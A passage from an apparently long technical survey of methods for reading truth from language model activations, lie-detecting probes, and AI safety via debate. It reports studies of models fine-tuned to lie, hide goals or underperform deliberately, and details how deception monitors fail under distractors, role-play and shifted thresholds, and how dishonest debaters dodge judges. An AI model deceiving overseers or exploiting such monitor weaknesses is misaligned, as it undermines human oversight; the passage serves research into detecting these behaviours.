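CCS was four percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers. Putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt cut one model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. But correctly answered questions affected the models in much the same way, so the model may have been reacting to an unusual prompt rather than imitating the errors. This weakens the test as evidence of hidden knowledge.

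Taking the first principal component (PCA) did nearly as well as CCS, although it does not optimize for consistency. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) found in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the two methods also give the same answer to individual questions more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would.

In Fry and colleagues' tests, PCA did slightly better than CCS, with 73.1% against 71.1%. Random directions averaged 63.9%, partly because the choice of sign rules out any score below 50%. CCS's lead over chance is therefore much smaller than it first appears. They also proposed a simpler loss. For a direction w of length one, let d be the difference w·a⁺ − w·a⁻ and s the sum w·a⁺ + w·a⁻. The loss is

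L = λ mean(s²) − (1 − λ) mean(d²)

A low loss means that the two activations lie far apart along w and on opposite sides of zero. Training with this loss reached 75.6% accuracy, but Fry and colleagues needed labels to choose λ. With λ = 0, the loss reduces to PCA. They conclude that CCS works because of the contrast pairs, and that several different losses can use them.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each term of the CCS loss in turn. On five datasets where CCS works well, accuracy averaged 96% with both terms, 94% with confidence alone and 65% with consistency alone. Consistency is easy to satisfy along any direction in which the activations hardly vary, since every output is then close to 0.5. The confidence term steers the probe towards directions with high variance instead. On its own, it doesn't push both outputs in a pair to 0 here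 because the normalized activations average zero and this version of the probe has no constant b, so the outputs can't all move the same way.

Schouten and Bloem's method minimizes the average of (w·a⁺)(w·a⁻), which is the same as setting λ to ½ in Fry and colleagues' loss. It has an exact solution, so unlike CCS, its result doesn't depend on random starting weights. It also ranks the other directions by how strongly they contrast the pairs. This ranking explained why CCS failed on COPA, a dataset of questions about the more likely cause or effect of an event, where it averaged 59%. The top direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, and the second predicted the right answer 70% of the time. A second strong direction suggests that the pairs contain more than one contrast, but they had to read the examples to find out what the first direction meant.

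### Any yes-or-no property can reach zero loss

Farquhar and colleagues prove that the CCS loss can't single out truth. Take any yes-or-no property h of the question, with h = 1 if the question has it and 0 if not. Let the probe output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The two outputs add up to one and one of them is zero, so both terms of the loss vanish. For example, h might be whether the question mentions an animal:

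| Question | Truth: p⁺, p⁻ | Mentions an animal: p⁺, p⁻ |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Are cats reptiles? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is 2 + 2 = 4? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Both probes have a loss of zero on every question, but the second one is right only half the time.

The result extends to imperfect probes. If a probe outputs 0.9 and 0.2 for a question, replacing these with 0.1 and 0.8 reverses the answer. The consistency term is 0.01 either way. The original confidence term changes, because it rewards outputs near 0 but not near 1. Farquhar and colleagues correct this by taking the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. Reversing any probe's answers on any set of questions then leaves the loss unchanged.

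The proof shows that such probes exist, but they may not be linear, and training may not find them. A defender of CCS could argue that few properties other than truth are both linear in the activations and prominent enough for training to find.

### Random words and other people's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by appending a distractor word to film reviews in the prompts, "Banana" to a random half and "Shed" to the rest. They trained each method from 50 random starts on the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Accuracy at telling positive from negative reviews fell to about 50% for CCS, PCA and k-means (a standard clustering method). PCA, k-means and many of the CCS probes instead sorted the reviews by the added word, with 100% accuracy.

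A more realistic distractor was a sentence giving the view of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". All three methods then predicted Alice's view instead of the sentiment of the review. The contrast pairs also ended in "positive" or "negative", so the probes may have detected only whether the last word matched the one in Alice's sentence, rather than a representation of her beliefs. In a model trained to follow instructions, the result was similarly clear only when Alice repeated her view several times.

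In a third experiment, the prompt showed Alice deliberately misclassifying texts about companies because she disliked capitalism, but it never gave her view of the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given about companies, while PCA and k-means mostly stayed correct. Farquhar and colleagues expect this kind of confound to persist even with better methods. A character's beliefs are as consistent as the model's own knowledge, so further consistency requirements wouldn't separate the two.

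### What normalization can and cannot remove

It isn't obvious why "Banana" should matter at all, since it appears in both texts of a pair and ought to cancel. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain that models also represent combinations of features, so the difference between the two answer words can depend on which random word follows. Suppose one coordinate of the activation has these values:

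| Added word | Positive text | Negative text | Positive, normalized | Negative, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 3 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| Shed | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The averages are 2 for the positive texts and −2 for the negative ones. Subtracting each from its own group removes the difference that all pairs share, but leaves a contrast whose sign depends on the random word. A probe on this coordinate would be perfectly consistent, and its confidence would be limited only by the size of its weight.

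Laurito and colleagues' repair, cluster normalization, first averages the two activations in each pair. This cancels what differs between them, including which one is true, and keeps what they share. They group similar averages into clusters and normalize each cluster separately. In the example, the banana texts have averages of 3 and −3, so normalizing them on their own gives zero, and the same happens with the shed texts. Results for Mistral-7B, in percent, were:

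| Prompt | CCS | CCS, clustered | PCA | PCA, clustered | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with random words | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Reviews with Alice's opinion | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |
| General claims, plain question | 66 | 65 | 66 | 66 | 81 |
| General claims, as a careful professor | 76 | 76 | 79 | 79 | 81 |

Clustering helped a lot against the random words and helped CCS against Alice's opinion. It made no difference in the last two rows, where the prompt either asked plainly whether a claim was true or introduced a professor who avoids common myths. No distractor divides these prompts into groups, so clustering had nothing to remove. The labelled probe did equally well with both wordings, so the information was present each time, but the unsupervised methods found it less easily with the plain wording.

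Across the models they tested, Laurito and colleagues generally found weaker distractor effects than Farquhar and colleagues had. They couldn't reproduce the experiment with Alice's dislike of capitalism on any of three models.

Normalization can even remove the information about truth. Suppose a coordinate is +1 for true texts and −1 for false ones. If Yes is the right answer to half the questions, the Yes texts average zero and the coordinate keeps its variance of 1. If Yes is right 90% of the time, they average 0.8 and the variance drops to 0.36. At 99% the variance is 0.04, and at 100% it is zero, so the coordinate disappears. Cluster normalization can do the same within any cluster where one answer dominates. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets, but without labels nobody can check the balance. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two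 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, give the example of searching for malicious code when nearly all the available code is harmless.

### Models trained to give wrong answers

These methods are meant to recover the truth when a model's output is false. To test this, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. In the addition task, for instance, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

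They trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true case above a random false one. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers had an AUROC of 0.53 against the truth, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts had 0.87. The table shows how much of this gap each method closed:

| Probe | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
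|---|---|---|
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| PCA on contrast pairs | 54% | 36% |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs, with labels | 75% | – |

CCS closed 54% of the gap, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71, so it recovered a fair amount of truth from prompts in which the model answered falsely. Both unsupervised methods also rarely followed the model's false output, whereas labelled probes often did in the later layers. The second column is the relevant one for a method without labels, because choosing only Alice's easy questions requires knowing where the model is truthful. Adding the rest made both methods much worse, possibly because the name in the prompt then acts as a distractor, like the random words. Mallen and colleagues conclude that the methods gain nothing directly from being unsupervised, and that the methods' advantage is a tendency to find representations of truth that don't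 depend on who is speaking.

The results were also sensitive to prompt style. Mixing ten or more styles of prompt reduced the share of the gap that CCS closed for Mistral-7B from 67% to about zero. Ending every prompt with the same question about factual correctness raised it to 52%.

Training a probe only on truthful prompts also leaves unclear what it has learned. The correct answer and the model's output always match on those prompts, so the probe could fit well by tracking either one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines this ambiguity with models that play a game. Probes trained on cases where the model cooperated still tracked the truth at middle layers when the model deceived, but their readings were inverted at later layers.

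### Newer methods

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025) keeps CCS and adds checks. The paper pairs a harmful statement with a safe one, sometimes by inserting "not", and asks the Yes-or-No question about each. A probe that rates both statements as true contradicts itself. The paper's contradiction index is 0.77 when the two probabilities are 0.85 and 0.88, and 0.20 when they are 0.92 and 0.14. As a control, "not" is replaced with a meaningless string, which should destroy the separation between the statements if the probe depends on the negation. It did in models that had separated the statements well. This check would expose a probe that only detects "Banana", but a probe for a character's opinions could pass, because those also reverse when someone inserts "not".

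Another approach works with the model's own labels instead of its activations. Internal coherence maximization, from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), searches for a set of true-or-false labels y for a list of claims x that maximizes

U = α Σᵢ log P( yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled claims ) − number of contradictions

The first term is high when the model can predict each label from the others. Like the terms of the CCS loss, it has a useless solution, in this case giving every claim the same label. Wen and colleagues rule this out with simple logical constraints, such as the rule that two different answers to a question can't both be true. This constraint also helps fix the sign that CCS leaves open, because two different answers can both be false.

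Fine-tuning on these labels worked as well as fine-tuning on correct ones for questions about common misconceptions and for GSM8K mathematics problems. It worked better than training on crowdworkers' labels for judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a reward model, which they then used to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant performed about as well on average as one trained with production-quality human labels, though worse on mathematics and coding.

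These results are much stronger than those of CCS, but the method still depends on which concept is most salient to the model. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method performed at chance. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason by treating coherence as a regularizer based on the pretrained model. This regularizer favours sets of labels that already have high joint probability under that model.

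Canavan and colleagues tested how far these successes depend on convenient datasets. They compared CCS and PCA with prompting methods, including one in which a model repeatedly relabels its own examples. They also included a probe trained on labelled number comparisons, hoping it would carry over to harder tasks. On mathematics problems, performance fell when the prompt included a character who agreed with one of the two solutions. On a set of political claims, most methods sorted statements by political leaning even when the prompt was about factual accuracy. They also performed poorly with unbalanced training sets and on questions with no definite answer, where a good method would give low confidence.

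No method performed reliably well on any of these challenges. Combining several unsupervised predictors, or adding labelled examples from an easier task, helped only in some cases. Unsupervised methods can now match human labels when the intended concept is the most prominent one in the data, but without labels there is still no dependable way to tell whether it is.

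## Detecting lies with probes trained on honest and dishonest prompts

Researchers can easily get labels by telling a model when to lie. Supervised deception probes are trained on these labels, and the best-known example comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

### From paired instructions to an alarm

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how to train the probe, and Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, describe how to use it:

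1. Take a simple factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal", and insert it as the model's reply to two different instructions. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other a dishonest person.
2. Record the activation at one layer for each token of the reply except the last five. The reply then breaks off at something like "The blue whale is the", before it becomes true or false.
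3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts from a single activation a which instruction came first: P(dishonest) = σ(w·a + b).
4. Score a new response by averaging w·a + b over its tokens.
5. Set the threshold so that 1% of replies to ordinary requests trigger an alarm. The usual source of these requests is a dataset called Alpaca.

The two replies in a contrast pair are identical, so the probe can only learn what the instruction changes. Researchers build many steering vectors for honesty from the same kind of pairs. Unlike a steering vector, logistic regression fits a constant b as well as a direction, because it is trained with a label for each activation. The constant fixes the level of the scores for text like the training statements, but not for other text.

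### Ranking and level

AUROC depends only on how often lies score above honest answers, so adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged. An alarm also depends on the level. Suppose someone sets the threshold at 1 using everyday chat, and every score then shifts by the same amount in other domains:

| Domain | Honest answers | Lies | AUROC | Honest answers flagged | Lies caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
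| Everyday chat | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | 1.5, 2.0, 2.6 | 1 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Fiction (+2) | 2.1, 2.3, 2.5 | 3.5, 4.0, 4.6 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Legal advice (−2) | −1.9, −1.7, −1.5 | −0.5, 0.0, 0.6 | 1 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Within each domain, every lie scores higher than every honest answer, yet every honest answer in fiction triggers the alarm and no lie in legal advice does. Pooling chat and fiction would reveal part of the problem, because the AUROC drops to 0.83 when some lies in chat score below honest answers in fiction. The fiction row is realistic, since Natarajan and colleagues found that the original probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

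Thresholds can also be wrong without a change of domain. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 96% of lies with a 1% false-alarm rate. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the method, they found that the released code used the average token score to classify each response, but set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all the calibration responses. Using averages for both lowered the share of lies caught on a role-play test from 96% to 73.2%. Pooling gives long responses more weight. If two of a hundred calibration responses are very short and score high, their tokens barely affect the pooled threshold, so both responses can exceed it and cause two false alarms when a 1% rate allows only one.

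The level failed more seriously on models that Cooney and colleagues had fine-tuned to lie. One of these models assumes that its user is female and adapts its answers accordingly, but denies knowing the user's gender. The team checked for such hidden beliefs in the models' written reasoning. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed:

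| | Median AUROC | Median balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, prompted to lie | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Models fine-tuned to lie | 0.75 | 0.52 |

If the scores of lies and honest answers followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold. The scores became worse at ranking lies apart from honest answers, and the threshold actually used discarded most of the information that remained in the ranking.

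Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, report ranking and level side by side for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. They used a logistic probe with its default threshold, a probability of 0.5. For comparison, they trained a separate probe on half of each test set, using the model's activations after a follow-up question:

| Type of lie | AUROC | Lies flagged | AUROC when trained on the same type |
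|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false | 0.84 | 99% | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 10% | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.31 | 76% | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of a dangerous topic | 0.13 | 0% | 0.95 |

In the third row, the probe flagged most of the lies even though it tended to rank them below honest answers. An AUROC can't be lower than the share of lies flagged times the share of honest answers not flagged, so the probe must also have flagged more than half of the honest answers. Some of the labels in this test may be wrong, since an automated check by Cooney and colleagues disagreed with 34% of the lie labels in another model's version of the dataset. The last column shows that the activations contained usable information about each type of lie, so the transferred probe was using the wrong direction, which changing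 the threshold can't fix.

When a probe's scores are wrong only in their overall level, a second subtraction can help. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) follow the model's answer with a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" They insert "Yes" as the reply, then "No", and take the difference between the two probe scores. Anything the context adds equally to both scores cancels, but a context that raised only one score would still shift the difference.

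### How much depends on the instruction pair

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the factual statements, the tokens and the layer. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, while the layer explained 2.7%, the statements 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

They conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of a statement. Both replies in a pair contain the same statement, so the effect of its content mostly cancels out. But a probe could also pass this test by detecting the instruction itself, or whether the reply fits the instruction.

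They then wrote pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as white lies, concealment and giving a convenient answer under pressure, along with many rewordings of the general instruction. On ten test datasets, the average AUROCs were:

| Instruction pair | Average AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.689 | – |
| One pair for all datasets, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 | +0.032 |
| Best deception type for each dataset, chosen from the test results | 0.797 | +0.108 |

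The larger gain is an upper limit, because the best of many noisy results looks good even when the probes are equally accurate. But luck doesn't explain all of the gain. When each dataset was split in half, the pair that did best on one half also did best on the other 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

Nearly a third of the larger gain comes from one dataset, in which models lie about well-known facts under pressure. On it, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.374 and the best matched probe had 0.697. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe usually ranked honest answers above lies, so just reversing its sign would have given 0.626.

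To test whether knowing the type of lie in advance helps, they also generated a new dataset for each of the 16 types. The probe matched to each type beat the original probe on 12 types and was among the best three on 8. Matching therefore helps on average, but it requires knowing what kind of lie to expect.

### Role-play

In one example from Natarajan and colleagues, a model played a Boeing spokesperson with instructions to protect the company's reputation, and it truthfully answered a question about faulty aircraft software. The original probe flagged this answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions to state the opposite of the truth did not. They suggest that the original probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

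von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on this problem. They had three models answer factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters who reject the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In this first test, the system prompt alone reveals which answers are false. For the second test, they therefore placed both answers after the character's prompt.

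They also built three tests in which truth runs against something that usually accompanies it:

- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples reward false answers, which makes the next false answer more likely than the true one.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but has no instruction to say so.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks this rule, and the false one, "[11]", follows it.

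The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where a value below 0.5 means that the probe tended to rate false answers as more truthful:

| Training data | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
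| Replies to "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Truthful and deceptive replies to the same prompt (DolusChat) | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions fell from 0.86 to below chance when the prompts no longer differed. Its training data may explain its low compliance score. In the version von Klinski and colleagues describe, all the statements are true. A true statement follows the honest instruction and breaks the dishonest one, so obedience and honesty always go together. Cutting off the last five tokens weakens this cue but may not remove it.

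Their new probe breaks the link through its training data. Two thirds of the examples are plain true and false statements. In the rest, the prompt tells the model to answer a question wrongly, but the labels are still based on the facts, so obedience predicts the wrong label. This removes only the confounds that someone has thought of, as does balancing the answer letters for a steering vector, and there are probably others. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three confound tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

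Whether these results count as failures depends on the purpose of the probe. Von Klinski and colleagues call an answer a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a helpful assistant. By this definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it denies that the Earth is round, even if the user asked for the role-play. The definition suits a monitor meant to flag false information, but a probe meant to detect an intention to deceive could reasonably leave role-play unflagged.

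### Instructed and spontaneous lies

A model that deceives on its own initiative has no instruction to lie. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested a detector on scenarios in which a model holds sensitive information that it could reveal or hide. Most of the deceptive responses came from prompts that told the model to deceive, but some appeared without any such instruction. The pooled AUC was 0.94 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 for a 70-billion-parameter one. They then measured how often a deceptive response scored above the truthful response to the same scenario:

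| | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of deceptive responses that were spontaneous | 9% | 4% |
| Paired AUC, spontaneous, detector trained on the model's own responses | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Paired AUC, spontaneous, detector trained on other models' responses | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Spontaneous lies flagged | 9% | 2% |

For instructed lies, the paired AUCs were between 0.90 and 1.00. Pooling instructed and spontaneous lies hides the gap in AUC between them because spontaneous lies are rare. A detector that ranks every instructed lie correctly and has an AUC of 0.53 on spontaneous lies would have a pooled AUC of 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.53 = 0.98.

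A small example shows how training on instructed lies could cause this. Suppose an activation has one coordinate for the effect of an instruction to lie and another for deception itself. Honest answers are at (0, 0), instructed lies at (3, 1) and spontaneous lies at (0, 1). The difference between instructed lies and honest answers is (3, 1), so a probe along that direction scores honest answers 0, instructed lies 10 and spontaneous lies 1. A threshold of 5, halfway between honest answers and instructed lies, misses every spontaneous lie.

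But the instruction can't be the whole explanation, because the detector trained on responses from other models had the same gap. Those responses come from DolusChat, which pairs truthful and deceptive responses to the same prompt. Spontaneous lies may be milder. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that many of them work by omission or euphemism, and that some reveal the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful response does. They therefore don't take the result as strong evidence that the detector is broken. The result does show that a detector's success on instructed lies is weak evidence that it will catch spontaneous ones.

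An experiment by Cooney and colleagues helps separate the effect of instructions from the effect of the type of lie. They instructed an ordinary model in writing to hide its knowledge of the user's gender, as their fine-tuned models do. The probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions still had a balanced accuracy of only 0.50, so it failed on this kind of lie even with an instruction present. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the instructed model but lower on the fine-tuned models, which suggests that fine-tuning itself made these lies harder for that probe to detect.

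### Choosing better pairs and directions

More varied instruction pairs don't reliably improve lie detection. When Cooney and colleagues trained probes on the pairs from Natarajan and colleagues, the median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 for Qwen 3.6 27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 for the closely related Qwen 3.5 27B. More flexible probes don't reliably help either. In tests by Moustafa and colleagues, a probe that could combine pairs of features had an average AUROC of 0.42, compared with 0.47 for a plain logistic probe.

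Another option is to keep the training data but restrict which directions the probe can use. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on role-play scenarios and tested them on other kinds of deception. They described each activation by its position along the first 100 principal components of the training data. They then used labelled examples from the test domain to search for a useful subset of these components, and found that 8 to 15 of them were enough for a probe trained only on role-play to transfer well.

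A monitor for a new domain wouldn't have those labels, so they also tried choosing components by meaning. A language model read the training examples at the two ends of each component, described the difference and rated how well it would carry over to other domains. The probe then used only the 19 top-rated components:

| Test | All directions | Chosen by meaning | Chosen with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
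| Hiding insider trading in a report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Deliberately underperforming | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

Choosing components by meaning closed 78% of the gap in the first test and 25% in the second. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full set, which suggests that the probe relied on features specific to role-play. These results come from one small model and one training set. They also cover only AUROC, so anyone using the probe would still need to find a threshold for the new domain.

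The best results so far come from changing both the data and the probe. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive examples. Many end with a follow-up question about an earlier answer. The earlier answer and the reply to the follow-up can each be honest or deceptive, in any combination, so a probe can't rely on the earlier answer alone. Their largest probe is a small transformer that reads several layers and many tokens at once.

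They tested the probe on two models that both deny having a particular hidden goal, but only one of them is lying. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, yet the probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. A threshold set on familiar data also worked here, catching 94% of the lies and flagging 3% of the honest denials. The models' activations might also differ because the models were trained separately, but in another test the probe distinguished a model's true hidden goal from other goals with an AUROC of up to 0.997. These results are much better than what Cooney and colleagues achieved in a similar setting a few months earlier, although researchers had still trained the hidden goals into the models.

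### When an imperfect probe is useful

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector will be one useful tool among several, even if it responds to misbehaviour in general rather than lies specifically. The strong hope is that detectors will support confident claims about what a model believes, such as a 95% probability that the model doesn't believe it has a certain goal.

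By the corrected figures, the original probe catches 73.2% of lies and flags 1% of honest responses, which makes it more useful for finding lies among many responses than for ruling out a lie in a particular one. Suppose 100 of 10,000 responses are lies. The probe flags about 73 lies and 99 honest responses, so a reviewer can find nearly three quarters of the lies by reading 172 responses instead of 10,000. But suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular denial is a lie. If the probe doesn't flag it, that probability only falls to 21%. Getting it down to 5% would require a probe that catches about 95% of lies with the same rate of false alarms. Asking the same question repeatedly may not help, because a probe that misses a lie once is likely to miss it again.

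The case for the weak hope is that people mainly want to prevent harm, whatever the model believes. A model could also have a harmful goal without being aware of it, and even a perfect lie detector would miss that goal. But the most dangerous plans may require a model to know its goal and hide it consistently. Evidence that a model is doing this would be more informative than a single bad action, which might be a mistake.

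Even the weak hope depends on the threshold. If a change of domain raised the false-alarm rate from 1% to 20%, the reviewer would have to read 1,980 honest responses to find the same 73 lies. Checking the false-alarm rate on honest responses from the new domain is therefore necessary and takes little work, although it can't measure how many lies the probe misses.

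## How debate lets a weak judge compare arguments

A lie detector looks for dishonesty inside the model that gives an answer. Debate adds a second model, which is rewarded for showing a judge that an answer is false. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train models on questions that people can't judge without help.

### The protocol

1. Two models see the same question.
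2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. A human judge reads the debate and decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
5. One model wins and the other loses, and training makes each of them better at winning.

After training, a model can answer questions directly, without a debate.

Suppose two debaters are advising a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which the judge prefers because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when the losing side has no reply that would change the judge's mind. The judge hasn't heard about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers, but if both debaters are strong, a single line of argument can stand in for all the others, because either debater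 would have chosen a better line if one existed. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a beginner can't evaluate a professional's moves but can count the score after two professionals have finished a game.

In a small first experiment, two agents argued over which handwritten digit a picture showed, and an image classifier judged from only the pixels they revealed. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The agents could choose which pixels to show but couldn't lie about them, and Irving and colleagues note that debate needs evidence that the agents can't falsify.

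### What optimal play could settle

Complexity theory classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast program H, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. They then ask which yes-or-no questions the judge can settle with different kinds of help:

| Help for the judge | The answer is yes if | Class |
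|---|---|---|
| None | H accepts q | P |
| One model supplies x | some x makes H accept | NP |
| A second model replies with y | some x makes H accept whatever y is | Σ₂P |
| The models keep taking turns | the first model can always win | PSPACE |

NP contains problems whose solutions are easy to check, even if they are hard to find. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes NP and probably far more.

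Counting prime numbers shows how a debate can settle a question that is too large for the judge. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. At each step Alice must say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half where the count is wrong:

| Range | Alice's counts | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
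| 9–16 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge only has to check that the counts add up and that 15 isn't prime. A range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers would take 100 steps. Bob can expose any false total, so Alice's best strategy is to give the true one. But the general result assumes that both debaters play optimally and have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy, not a prediction about real models.

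### What the payoff leaves free

*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) notes that the 2018 paper calls the game zero-sum but doesn't analyze this property further. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), one player's expected payoff is the probability p that the judge accepts its case, and the other player's is 1 − p. If the judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the two cases have persuasiveness a and b, then p = σ(a − b). The payoffs therefore depend only on the difference in persuasiveness, which makes debate a contrast objective that leaves the overall level free. Debaters with equally persuasive cases each win half the time, whether a and b are both 10 or both 0.

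Because one debater wins only when the other loses, the debaters' average reward is useless as a measure of progress. When *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) tested debates on questions about common misconceptions, the debaters' performance stayed constant, as expected, while the judge's performance rose with its general ability.

Economists call a contest that rewards rank instead of output a rank-order tournament, a subject that goes back to Lazear and Rosen (1981). Such contests can encourage sabotage, because lowering a rival's score by one point helps as much as raising one's own. Suppose winning is worth 1, and each of two equal debaters can improve its own case by e, at a cost of e²/2, and damage the other's by k, at a cost of k²/4. In an even contest, either kind of effort raises the chance of winning at a rate of 1/4, the slope of the sigmoid at zero. Each debater therefore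 raises e and k until their marginal costs, e and k/2, equal 1/4, which gives e = 0.25 and k = 0.5. Both cases end up 0.25 points worse than if neither debater had done anything, and each debater still wins half the time.

In a debate, though, attacking the opponent's case can help the judge. A debater might point out a real error in a bad case or confuse the judge about a good one, and both attacks earn the same reward if they lower the opponent's score equally. The contrast is informative only if true claims are easier to defend. Irving and colleagues make this their central claim, writing that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say that only experiments can show where it holds. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) see a basic tension in debate, because persuading the judge may not be the same as finding the truth.

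In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested the game with human debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters avoided precise answers, steered the discussion away from weak points and reinterpreted their own ambiguous statements. The revised rules therefore limit each round to one disputed claim and allow cross-examination. A debater can question a copy of its opponent saved when the opponent made a statement, so the copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) studies debate without a fixed structure.

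Rewarding only the win also encourages false confidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, an honest debater says 98%, and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the number closer to the outcome wins, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead base each debater's score on the logarithm of the probability that debater gave to the actual outcome. The dishonest debater then scores 0.02 higher than the honest one when the claim is true but 5.3 lower when it is false, which averages to about 0.09 lower. The payoff is still the difference between the two scores, but each debater's average score is now highest when they state the true probability.

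### Arguments with a hidden flaw

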